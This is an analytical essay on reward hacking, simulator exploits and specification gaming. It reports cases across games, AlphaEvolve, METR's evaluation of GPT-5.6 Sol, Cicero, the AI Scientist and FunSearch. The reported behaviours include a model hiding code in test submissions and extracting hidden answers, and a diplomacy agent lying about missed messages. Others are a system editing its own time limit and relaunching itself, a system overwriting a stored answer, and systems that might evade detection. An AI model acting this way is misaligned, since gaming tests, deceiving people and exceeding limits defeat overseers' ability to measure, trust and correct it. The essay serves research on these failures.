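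Pan and colleagues also varied other kinds of strength. In *Riverraid*, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. They list the flawed reward used there among the four harmless ones, presumably because the list reflects network size, so whether stronger search exploits more can depend on the kind of strength. In a traffic task, finer control of the cars' acceleration lowered the true reward but left the flawed reward about the same. This is weaker evidence, because a better exploit should have raised the flawed reward too.

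Nearly all of these are objective exploits, because the traffic simulator correctly modeled what happens when a car stops on a ramp. The exception came from a *Riverraid* reward for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Some agents used a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game continues. Despite this bug, larger networks trained on the same reward generally flew better, shot less and survived longer, which also raised their game score, the true reward in this case.

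### Why the change can be sudden

An agent's behaviour can change suddenly even when its ability improves gradually. Suppose an ordinary strategy reliably earns 8 points, while an exploit earns 20 points when the agent carries it out correctly and nothing otherwise. The exploit has the higher average score once the agent succeeds more than 40% of the time. If larger networks gradually raise that success rate from 30% to 50%, the best available average score rises gradually from 8 to 10. But the search switches to the exploit at 40%, and if the exploit is worthless to the designer, the true value drops from 8 to zero.

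The true reward gives no warning of this switch, because the agent behaves well until it happens. In the rare-bug calculation, quality also improves until the search is large enough to find the bug. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating from visible trends will miss some exploits, which seems right.

### Hallucinating the goal in NetHack

*NetHack* is a dungeon game from 1987. In one research task based on it, an agent has to find the Oracle, a character several levels down, and receives a reward of 50 only when it succeeds. An agent that starts with random moves almost never gets there, so it gets almost no reward to learn from.

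In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) added a second reward based on a language model's judgments of progress. They gave the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 pairs of in-game messages and had it pick the one that better indicated progress. For instance, it picked a message about a staircase over "It's solid stone." They trained a small network to turn these choices into a reward, and trained the agent on the sum of the two rewards.

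The agent scored well on the Oracle task but hardly ever left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mould, then killed the mould and ate its corpse, which causes hallucinations. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other characters. The agent waited near a monster without attacking it until the monster looked like the Oracle, and the program then marked the task complete. Dharna and colleagues report a 40% success rate, while the 2023 version of the paper reports about 30%.

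The game simulated the hallucination correctly, but the success condition was flawed because it checked how a nearby character appeared rather than what it was. By the test in the first section, this is an objective exploit, though a small change to the program removes it. Klissarov and colleagues made that change by counting success only when the agent was not hallucinating. The agent then reached the real Oracle, though less often, so it could do the intended task, but the exploit had been easier.

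Agents trained on the task reward alone found neither the Oracle nor the mould trick. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers speculated that the language model's reward had made the search more powerful and exposed the agent to rarer parts of the game. A comparison of model sizes gives this some support. The agent completed the task much less consistently with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 than with the largest version. Since the agent normally succeeded by hallucinating, the exploit probably became more common as the language model grew.

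Another experiment complicates this explanation. Klissarov and colleagues kept the game, the algorithm and the size of the language model the same, but reworded the model's instructions without much changing their meaning. The agent then learned to descend and find the Oracle as intended. Search strength helped make the exploit reachable, but whether the agent settled on it depended on the wording of the instructions.

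### The crafting table that was not there

A better-informed search avoided an exploit in *Minecraft*, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. OpenAI's Video PreTraining project (VPT) first trained a model to imitate people in many online videos, then used reinforcement learning to teach it particular goals. Dharna and colleagues describe a glitch that spoiled this second stage. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory without being crafted. The item is useless, but it still earned reward.

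The general model learned to collect rewards for phantom crafting tables. Without a real table it could not make a wooden pickaxe, so it never reached the more valuable items. A version specialised in the first few minutes of human play did not get stuck this way. The researchers attribute this to its stronger habit of gathering wood and crafting properly, which led it to the later rewards often enough to make the glitch a poor choice, since a phantom table earns one reward and then blocks everything that depends on a real one.

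Although the specialised model learned from a narrower part of the game, it was the stronger searcher for this task, directing its attempts more effectively towards a high score. This is only one comparison, and the researchers offered their explanation as a hypothesis.

Limited starting material may also have contributed to an exploit in ACES, a system in which one language model writes programming puzzles and another labels the skills each puzzle requires. ACES aims to collect puzzles that cover many combinations of skills. Dharna and colleagues report that when researchers started it with only three puzzles, the first model added comments listing skills the code did not need, and the second model copied those skills into its labels. To prevent this, the researchers hid the comments from the labelling model. Dharna and colleagues do not say whether starting with more puzzles prevented the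 exploit.

### Loopholes in a mathematical score

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is an evolutionary algorithm in which a language model rewrites candidate programs and a separate program, the verifier, scores the results. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied it to 67 problems in areas such as geometry and number theory. In its usual mode, each candidate is itself a search procedure with a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds, so one call to the language model can start a search through millions of constructions.

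AlphaEvolve sometimes found loopholes in the scoring instead of genuine solutions, which Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". Some loopholes came from a "leaky verifier", which checks a condition at a limited number of points when the condition should hold everywhere. AlphaEvolve also exploited degenerate solutions and scoring that was too forgiving of approximate solutions.

For example, suppose a problem requires a function that is never negative, and the verifier checks it only at x = 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on. The function cos(2000πx) passes because it equals 1 at every one of those points, but it equals −1 halfway between them. Checking ten times as many points would catch this function but not cos(20000πx), which oscillates ten times as fast.

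A reliable repair also has to cover the gaps between the checked points. If the function is never steeper than L and the points are a distance δ apart, it can fall by at most Lδ/2 between any checked point and the midpoint of the gap beside it. A verifier that requires a value of at least Lδ/2 at every checked point therefore guarantees that the function is never negative between them. For the cosine, L is about 6,283 and Lδ/2 is about 3.1, so this verifier would reject it.

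Numerical tolerance creates a similar problem. A verifier that treats two distances as equal when they differ by less than a billionth will accept any set of points that all lie within a billionth of each other. Exact arithmetic, or a minimum spacing between the points, would prevent this.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that evaluation environments need careful and robust design. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), a later study that uses AlphaEvolve, explicitly makes this design part of the mathematician's job. In a simple example from the paper, the scoring program rejects malformed answers and may subtract a small penalty for numerical instability. Such a penalty is safe only if it is larger than any increase in score that an answer can get from the instability.

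Georgiev and colleagues also varied the strength of the search on one problem. With 20 parallel threads, AlphaEvolve beat the best published bound much faster than with two. A cheaper language model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but cost less overall. On a harder problem, the cheaper model could not find the most elaborate constructions. These comparisons measured speed, cost and score. The researchers did not also count loopholes, which could have shown whether exploits became more common as the search got stronger.

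The same powerful search produced both the cheating and the successes. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved slightly on the best known result in 23 of the 67 problems and matched it in another 36. Mathematics suits this kind of search unusually well because people can check a finished construction without trusting the program that scored it.

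### GPT-5.6 Sol and the hidden tests

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it could not obtain a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the answer depended on how it counted cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
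|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it would later have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating among the public models that METR had evaluated with the same agent software.

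The estimate is so sensitive because few tasks determine its upper end. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. A few successes on long tasks can therefore change the estimate a lot, and excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative tasks.

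Sol's record does not show that cheating simply rises with ability. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 when cheating counts as failure, and Opus 4.6 is presumably among the public models that cheated less. The comparison is rough because the usual method gives Sol no credit for tasks it cheated on but might have solved honestly. But METR judged from other evidence that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. Different training could explain the difference in cheating, and METR believes that prompts and task wording also affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions.

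METR's test is also a different kind of evidence from a training run, because the tests did not train Sol to exploit their flaws. Sol found the flaws while working on each task, with whatever habits it already had.

### From test programs back to physics

The flaws in these recent cases are in programs that check answers, such as a success check in *NetHack* or a hidden test suite. These programs don't compute forces or collisions, but they are stand-ins, as simulators are. A test suite stands in for the judgement that a piece of software works. Selecting by score therefore favours solutions that exploit errors in the test suite, just as it favours those that exploit errors in a simulator.

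Findings about how a search reaches a flaw are less likely to carry over from simulated creatures to language models. Sims's creatures could find an integration error only by making movements that triggered it and raised their scores. A model that reads and writes code can inspect a grading program, guess where it is weak and test the guess. Greater ability should therefore help more with flaws in code the model can read than with contact errors that a robot can trigger only through an awkward sequence of movements. A language model that could read a physics engine's code might have the same advantage there, but none of these cases tested that.

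### Trend, threshold or reach

The evidence that stronger search generally exploits more flaws is weak. Pan and colleagues provide the best count, but they built the flaws into the rewards, so their result of five out of nine is little guide to ordinary rewards. The *NetHack* and *Minecraft* cases became known because something went wrong, and METR compared models that differ in much more than strength.

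Search had to reach a certain strength before it exploited a simulator, but that threshold differed from task to task. A fairly small search was enough for Sims's swimmers, whereas box surfing took hundreds of millions of episodes. The threshold depends on how much search is needed to reach the particular flaw.

The cases best fit the view that stronger search finds more of a simulator's flaws and also more of the good solutions. Its final choice then depends largely on which earns more reward. The phantom crafting table earned less in the long run than legitimate crafting, and the model that could reach the later rewards avoided it. The false Oracle gave exactly the same reward as the real one and was easier to reach, so a more capable agent still had no reason to give it up. If this view is right, stronger search will abandon exploits that lead to no further reward and keep those that earn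 at least as much as the intended behaviour.

This is an interpretation of a few cases, and the reworded *NetHack* prompt shows that payoffs in the task are not the only factor. Researchers could test the interpretation by planting several known flaws with different payoffs in one simulator, running the same search at several strengths, and recording how often it finds each flaw and how often it keeps using it.

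### Whether understanding the intent helps

Language models often encode some information about what their designers want, which evolutionary algorithms lack. Dharna and colleagues argue that such models have not reduced these failures and can "supercharge" them. Their examples show that exploits continue but do not compare how often models with and without this information exploit the same task.

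In *NetHack*, players start with a pet, and an agent can gain points by killing it. An agent trained on the game's score killed the pet 99.4% of the time. An agent trained only on Llama 2's preferences did so 33.4% of the time, with wide variation, and still scored higher. Those preferences reflected the ordinary human view that one should not kill a pet. But when Klissarov and colleagues told the model to prefer agents that engage in combat, the resulting reward encouraged attacks on the pet.

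In that experiment, Llama 2's knowledge of the task's purpose made a difference because it was part of the reward. It did not prevent the mould trick, because the model evaluated only short messages, not whether a hallucinated Oracle should count. The agent that ate the mould had no access to this knowledge.

Sol had been given the instructions, and some of its cheating used strategies they ruled out. METR also lists concealing misbehaviour among Sol's tendencies, which suggests that the model could at least sometimes tell what people would object to. A system that knows the designer's intent can use that knowledge to avoid exploits or to find and hide them, depending on what its training rewarded.

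A lower rate of detected cheating in a later model would therefore be ambiguous. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer of these tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. It says an ordinary pre-release evaluation cannot rule this out, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

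## What the cases imply for arguments about AI risk

Some AI researchers cite simulator exploits and objective exploits as evidence about the dangers of future systems that will act in the real world. In its most ambitious version, the argument has three steps:

1. Some behaviours that would score well for an AI system would also do serious harm.
2. A strong search explores a wide range of behaviours and keeps whatever scores best.
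3. Developers should therefore expect a strong search to produce harmful behaviour, instead of merely allowing for the possibility.

The first two statements are hard to dispute, but the conclusion does not follow from them alone.

### From possible to expected

Stronger search raises the risk of harm only if harmful behaviours tend to score higher than the rest. Suppose one behaviour in 1,000 is harmful. If harm is unrelated to score, the best-scoring behaviour has a one in 1,000 chance of being harmful, whether the search tries a hundred behaviours or a billion. Now suppose the scores of harmless behaviours are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and harmful behaviours follow the same distribution but score one point higher on average. Then about 1.7% of the behaviours that score above 3 are harmful, as are about 10% of those that score above 5.

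Simulator exploits always come with higher scores, because the simulator's error raises the score. Harm to people or equipment doesn't automatically do so, but it tends to accompany high scores when avoiding it takes effort or rules out something useful, and the objective doesn't reward avoiding it. The agents that kept highway traffic fast by stopping a car on the ramp are a mild example.

Three other conditions have to hold. The search must be able to reach the harmful behaviour, the developers must fail to catch it in time, and the behaviour must still work outside the training environment. If each of the four conditions had a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones did, harm would follow about 6% of the time; at 90% each, about 66%. An anecdote can show that some of these conditions held together once, but not how likely any of them is.

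### What the researchers claim

*Specification gaming*, an essay from the AI company DeepMind by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), draws on a list of around 60 cases in which a system satisfied the literal terms of its task without doing what the designer intended. In one, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face while the robot was not touching the block. The arm flipped the red block over, so that its bottom face pointed upwards. Flipping is much easier than stacking and, if the blocks are equally tall, earns the same reward, because either way the bottom face is one block's height above the table.

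Krakovna and colleagues argue that a very good algorithm "might be able to find an intricate solution" that a poorer one would miss, so specifying the task correctly would matter more as algorithms improve. They think such problems will probably become more challenging, but they do not estimate how often an exploit will do harm.

Dharna and colleagues go further, saying we should expect that training a model on a stand-in for people's preferences "will often incentivize behaviors that exploit weaknesses in the proxy objective". In their view, retraining a model after each newly discovered exploit cannot reliably prevent others, and the result may be an arms race between safeguards and ways around them. They are more careful about catastrophe, writing only that the worst fears about AI could come true if researchers fail to solve the problem.

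Both groups say that designers should plan for exploits, and that disaster is possible. The cases are fairly good evidence that exploits need planning for, even though researchers selected them for being striking. How much the cases support the fear of disaster depends on what kind of flaw a system exploits and what happens afterwards.

### When the program is the task

The best-known success of strong search is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line. Players learn to make such moves only on the third or fourth line, and David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, recalled in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move turned out to be brilliant, and AlphaGo won the game. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, trained for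 40 days by playing against itself. It rediscovered the standard corner patterns that people had refined over many centuries, then replaced some of them with its own. Top players now study these new patterns.

AlphaGo could not have found a simulator exploit, however much it searched. The rules of Go are the task itself, so a program that applies them correctly computes exactly what would happen on a real board, and the error X defined earlier is zero for every strategy. The objective was also right, because the designers wanted the program to win and rewarded it for winning. AlphaGo is therefore good evidence that strong search can find excellent and unexpected solutions, but it is no evidence about how strong search behaves in an imperfect simulator.

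Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and the flipped Lego block at opposite ends of a spectrum from correct to incorrect task specifications. They add that nobody has an objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. That is too pessimistic for Go, where the final result is an objective test, but the problem is real when the designers can't write down what they want.

An exact simulator does not protect against a wrong objective. In the video game *CoastRunners*, players race boats and also earn points by hitting targets along the course. Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to maximize its score, assuming that this would lead it to finish the race. The game ran as programmed, but the agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into others, yet it scored 20% more than human players on average.

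A 2021 competition based on *NetHack* had a similar outcome. The aim of the game is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface, but success is so rare that researchers usually train agents on the game's score. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there.

A simulator of a physical system never has exact rules, but it can still be good enough. Mario Krenn, a physicist, wrote a program that computes how lasers, beam splitters and other laboratory components transform light. A search algorithm combined these components into virtual experiments to look for complex forms of entanglement, a quantum connection between particles. Krenn believed the resources he gave it could produce at most nine-dimensional entanglement, but a week later it had found a ten-dimensional state.

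This looked just like a simulator exploit when judged by its score. After days of discussion with his supervisor, Krenn realised that the algorithm had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that he had not known about. The technique led him and his colleagues to a link between quantum optics and graph theory, and several laboratories have since observed some of the effects this theory predicts. William Punch's search for carbon structures also went beyond what the physicists expected, but in a region where their energy model was badly wrong.

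Nobody can write down the complete rules of the tasks that matter most in arguments about AI risk, such as managing traffic or doing research, so any simulator of them is a stand-in for reality, as in Krenn's and Punch's cases. To find out which of those two cases their own simulator resembles, developers would have to compare it with reality on the behaviours the search prefers, not only on typical ones.

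### Whether repairs come in time

A tokamak is a fusion reactor that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. Researchers at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to control the magnetic coils. The physicists had spent years refining conventional controllers for this job. The first successful network held the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible.

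The controller did this with coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. According to Martin Riedmiller, one of the lead researchers, the physicists asked the team not to use the strategy again because they feared it would eventually break the reactor. The team retrained the network without control of those coils, and the new controller worked without the strain.

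This was an objective exploit by the test in the first section, since the plasma really was stable and the objective left out wear on the machine. The strategy ran on expensive equipment before anyone objected, which supports the pessimists. But the physicists noticed the problem quickly, a single repair was enough, and Dharna and colleagues mention no damage. It did take specialists who knew what each coil was for to notice the problem.

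Other repairs were simpler. A programmer rewarded an agent in *Pokémon Red* for reaching unfamiliar screens, and it stayed in the first town because the animated water and flowers kept changing the screen. He raised the threshold for what counted as unfamiliar, and the agent moved on. In another project, people watched a simulated robot hand on a screen and judged whether it was holding an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

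Hide-and-seek and Punch's carbon model are less encouraging cases, because new exploits appeared after the first repair. Whether developers can eventually remove every exploit depends on how many new ones their repairs introduce. If a system starts with K exploits that outscore the intended behaviour, and each repair removes one and introduces q new ones on average, the developers will need about K/(1 − q) repairs. With five exploits, that is about six repairs if q is 0.2 and 50 if q is 0.9. If q is 1 or more, they should not expect to finish.

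No study of these cases measures q. Dharna and colleagues claim that retraining is unreliable, and part of their evidence is the digital organisms that stopped replicating during Charles Ofria's tests. They leave out Ofria's second repair, which replaced the test with direct measurement and worked. The case is therefore better evidence that patching a test is unreliable than that repair in general is unreliable.

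The organisms also bear on a disagreement about whether AI systems will show warning signs before they become dangerous. An optimist can argue that the systems will improve gradually, so clumsy or harmless attempts at deception should appear well before any that could cause a catastrophe, giving developers time to respond. A pessimist can reply that a sufficiently capable system would behave well whenever misbehaviour might be noticed, so the warnings could stop just as the danger grew. In Ofria's experiment, selection alone produced programs that behaved differently when tested, though they had no understanding of the test. He caught this in the main environment, so developers would have a similar chance only if they kept measuring a system after deployment and its early misbehaviour did limited damage.

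Safeguards can change the form of a problem without removing it. Cicero is a program that plays the negotiation game *Diplomacy*, and its developers tried to keep its messages consistent with its plans. When an honest reply would have revealed that it was about to betray an ally, Cicero sometimes sent nothing. Afterwards it apologised and falsely claimed to have missed the ally's messages.

The AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to run machine learning experiments and write papers about them, had a two-hour limit on running code. When one experiment took too long, the system edited its code to raise the limit to four hours instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it added a command that relaunched its own script endlessly. Its developers told Dharna and colleagues that such attempts are "easy to spot and patch" at current levels of ability, but they wondered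 about more devious systems. The code that GPT-5.6 Sol hid in its submissions to reveal METR's tests was already less crude, although METR found it too.

People may also be overconfident about spotting the next exploit. Lehman and colleagues warn about hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened, and point out that, for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them. Reading a reward function carefully therefore can't replace running a search on it and observing the result.

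Developers could measure how well they notice exploitable flaws by planting some. Suppose they add 20 known flaws to a training environment, and independent reviewers find 15 of them along with 30 natural flaws. If the reviewers also found three-quarters of the natural flaws, there were about 40 in total, and about ten remain undiscovered. This estimate would be too low if the planted flaws were easier to find than the natural ones. Repeating the exercise after each round of repairs would show whether the number of undiscovered flaws was falling.

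### Lost ability and misdirected ability

A behaviour that relies on false physics stops working when the physics is right. A simulated swimmer that gets its speed from integration errors, for example, would hardly move in real water. Ha and Schmidhuber, in a passage that Dharna and colleagues quote, warned that a policy which exploits a learned simulator "will fail in the actual environment". Singh's walking policies failed in this way, falling in every MuJoCo episode.

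An agent that exploits a flawed objective keeps its skill outside the simulator. The boat in *CoastRunners* steered well enough to hit moving targets on time, and a real boat with the same skill and objective would also circle the lagoon. Dharna and colleagues remark that it would be concerning if the boat-racing agents were driving real cars. A car whose policy relied on a simulator's incorrect friction would probably skid off the first bend, whereas one with a wrong objective could drive skilfully to somewhere nobody wanted it to go.

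A system that loses its ability outside the simulator can still be dangerous. A falling robot can injure somebody, and one of Feldt's brake programs could have torn a real aircraft apart with the enormous force that his simulator computed as zero. But these are familiar kinds of accidents, and engineers can look for them with crash tests and trial runs. The system doesn't adapt when someone tries to stop it, and it usually fails the first time it runs on the real machine. Arguments about catastrophic AI risk generally concern systems that remain competent while they do the wrong thing, so Sims's swimmers are a poor model for them and the tokamak controller is a better one.

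The robot hand that fooled its viewers falls between the two. It never learned to grasp, so it would be useless for picking things up in a real workshop. But an exploit aimed at an evaluator still works in the real world when the method of evaluation is the same. If people in the workshop judged the hand through a single camera, the trick could work as well as it did in training.

Krakovna and colleagues anticipate the objection that simulator bugs are irrelevant because the real world has none. They describe a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They argue that the underlying problem is "a failure of abstraction", meaning that the designers made a false assumption about the system the robot would act in. Designers of a real traffic-management system could make the same kind of mistake if they assumed that the road network's software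 had no bugs or security holes.

The designers' mistake is indeed similar in the two cases, but the consequences are very different. The sliding robot used a flaw that exists in the simulator and not in the world. The traffic system would use a flaw that exists in the world and not in the designers' picture of it. What a search can do with a flaw depends on where the flaw is:

| Where the flaw exists | Can a search in the simulator find it? | Would the behaviour work in reality? |
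|---|---|---|
| Only in the simulator | Yes | No |
| Only in the real world | No | Yes, if the system finds it some other way |
| In both | Yes | Yes |

A traffic system trained only in a simulator that lacks the real software's security hole could not practise using it. This limits what we can infer from the simulator cases about flaws in real infrastructure. The hole becomes a concern if developers copy the real software into the simulator, which they might do to make training more accurate, or if the system keeps learning after deployment.

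Even then, trial and error might not find this scheme. Complicated harmful schemes often resemble box surfing in that they take many steps and earn little reward until the last one, and failed attempts at this scheme might also disrupt traffic and lower the reward. The argument from search strength is therefore much more worrying for systems that can work out the steps by reasoning than for those that have to find each one by chance.

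To measure how much ability policies that exploit errors keep outside the simulator, researchers could train policies on tasks with known errors in the simulator or the objective, then run them all on the physical system. They would need to record whether each policy could still steer, grasp or balance, as well as how far its score dropped. Existing transfer experiments mostly report success at the intended task, which is low both for a policy that falls over and for one that competently does something else.

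### A system that can correct its own model

Nearly all the policies described so far learned in a simulator that they could not change. A system that plans ahead uses a model of the world to predict the results of several actions and picks the action with the best predicted result. It is subject to the optimizer's curse, because its model is likely to overestimate the result of the action it picks. But once it acts, it can compare the actual result with the prediction and correct the model.

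Suppose a system's model assigns an action a value of 20 points when it is really worth 2, and a reliable alternative is worth 8. A fixed policy trained on this model will choose the bad action and lose 6 points every time. If the system instead moves its estimate halfway towards the actual result after each attempt, the estimate falls from 20 to 11 and then to 6.5. That is below 8, so the system switches to the alternative, having lost 12 points in total.

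AlphaGo Zero learned under ideal conditions for correcting errors. It chose moves with the help of a neural network that estimated who was winning, and these estimates could be wrong. Every finished game showed who had won, and losing did no harm, so the program could make millions of errors and learn from them.

Outside games, correction is less dependable. It comes too late if the first mistake destroys the machine. It also does little when the model underestimates the value of an action, since the system never tries that action and so never learns that it is better. Some results, such as slow wear on a tokamak's coils, are hard to observe. A planner with a correctable model is still less likely than a fixed policy to keep relying on false physics, so exploits like the swimmers' should be a smaller problem for it.

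However, a better model does not improve the objective. If a traffic system is rewarded for average speed, and its model understates how much faster the highway flows when cars wait on the ramp, experience will correct the model and the system will hold back more cars. Exploiting a simulator's flaw would have made the system less capable in the real world. Correcting the model restores that capability, which the system uses to pursue whatever objective it has. For somebody worried about competent systems with wrong objectives, the planner is therefore more of a concern than the fixed policy, even though it makes fewer mistakes about the world.

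Krakovna and colleagues ask whether researchers could design agents that correct their designers' false assumptions instead of gaming them. Learning from experience isn't enough. A traffic system that discovers a security hole has already corrected the assumption that the software was secure, but it could still use the hole. It could also treat the discovery as a sign that its instructions did not cover the situation, and report it. To do the latter, the system needs some information about what the designers wanted beyond the reward itself, and its training must favour acting on that information.

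A system that acts in the world may also be able to change its own objective, because its reward function is stored on a physical computer. Krakovna and colleagues call this reward tampering and contrast it with training in a sandboxed simulator, where they assume that the agent cannot affect the task specification. That assumption does not always hold. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes and revises programs, found large new solutions to a mathematical problem about sets of points. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch also found where the correct answer was stored in the computer's memory and changed it to make it easier to match.

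FunSearch did this without false physics or a robot. The memory was part of the real computer, so by the table above the flaw was in the world as well as in the training environment. The case is a closer precedent for reward tampering than anything a simulated creature has done, although it only produced a worthless score.

Researchers could test the effect of correction directly by building a learned simulator with a known physical error and a known flaw in its objective. They could then compare a fixed policy, a planner that never updates its model and a planner that does, running each in the true environment for a long time. If the reasoning here is right, the planner that updates its model should soon stop relying on the physical error but exploit the flawed objective at least as much as the others, and probably more.
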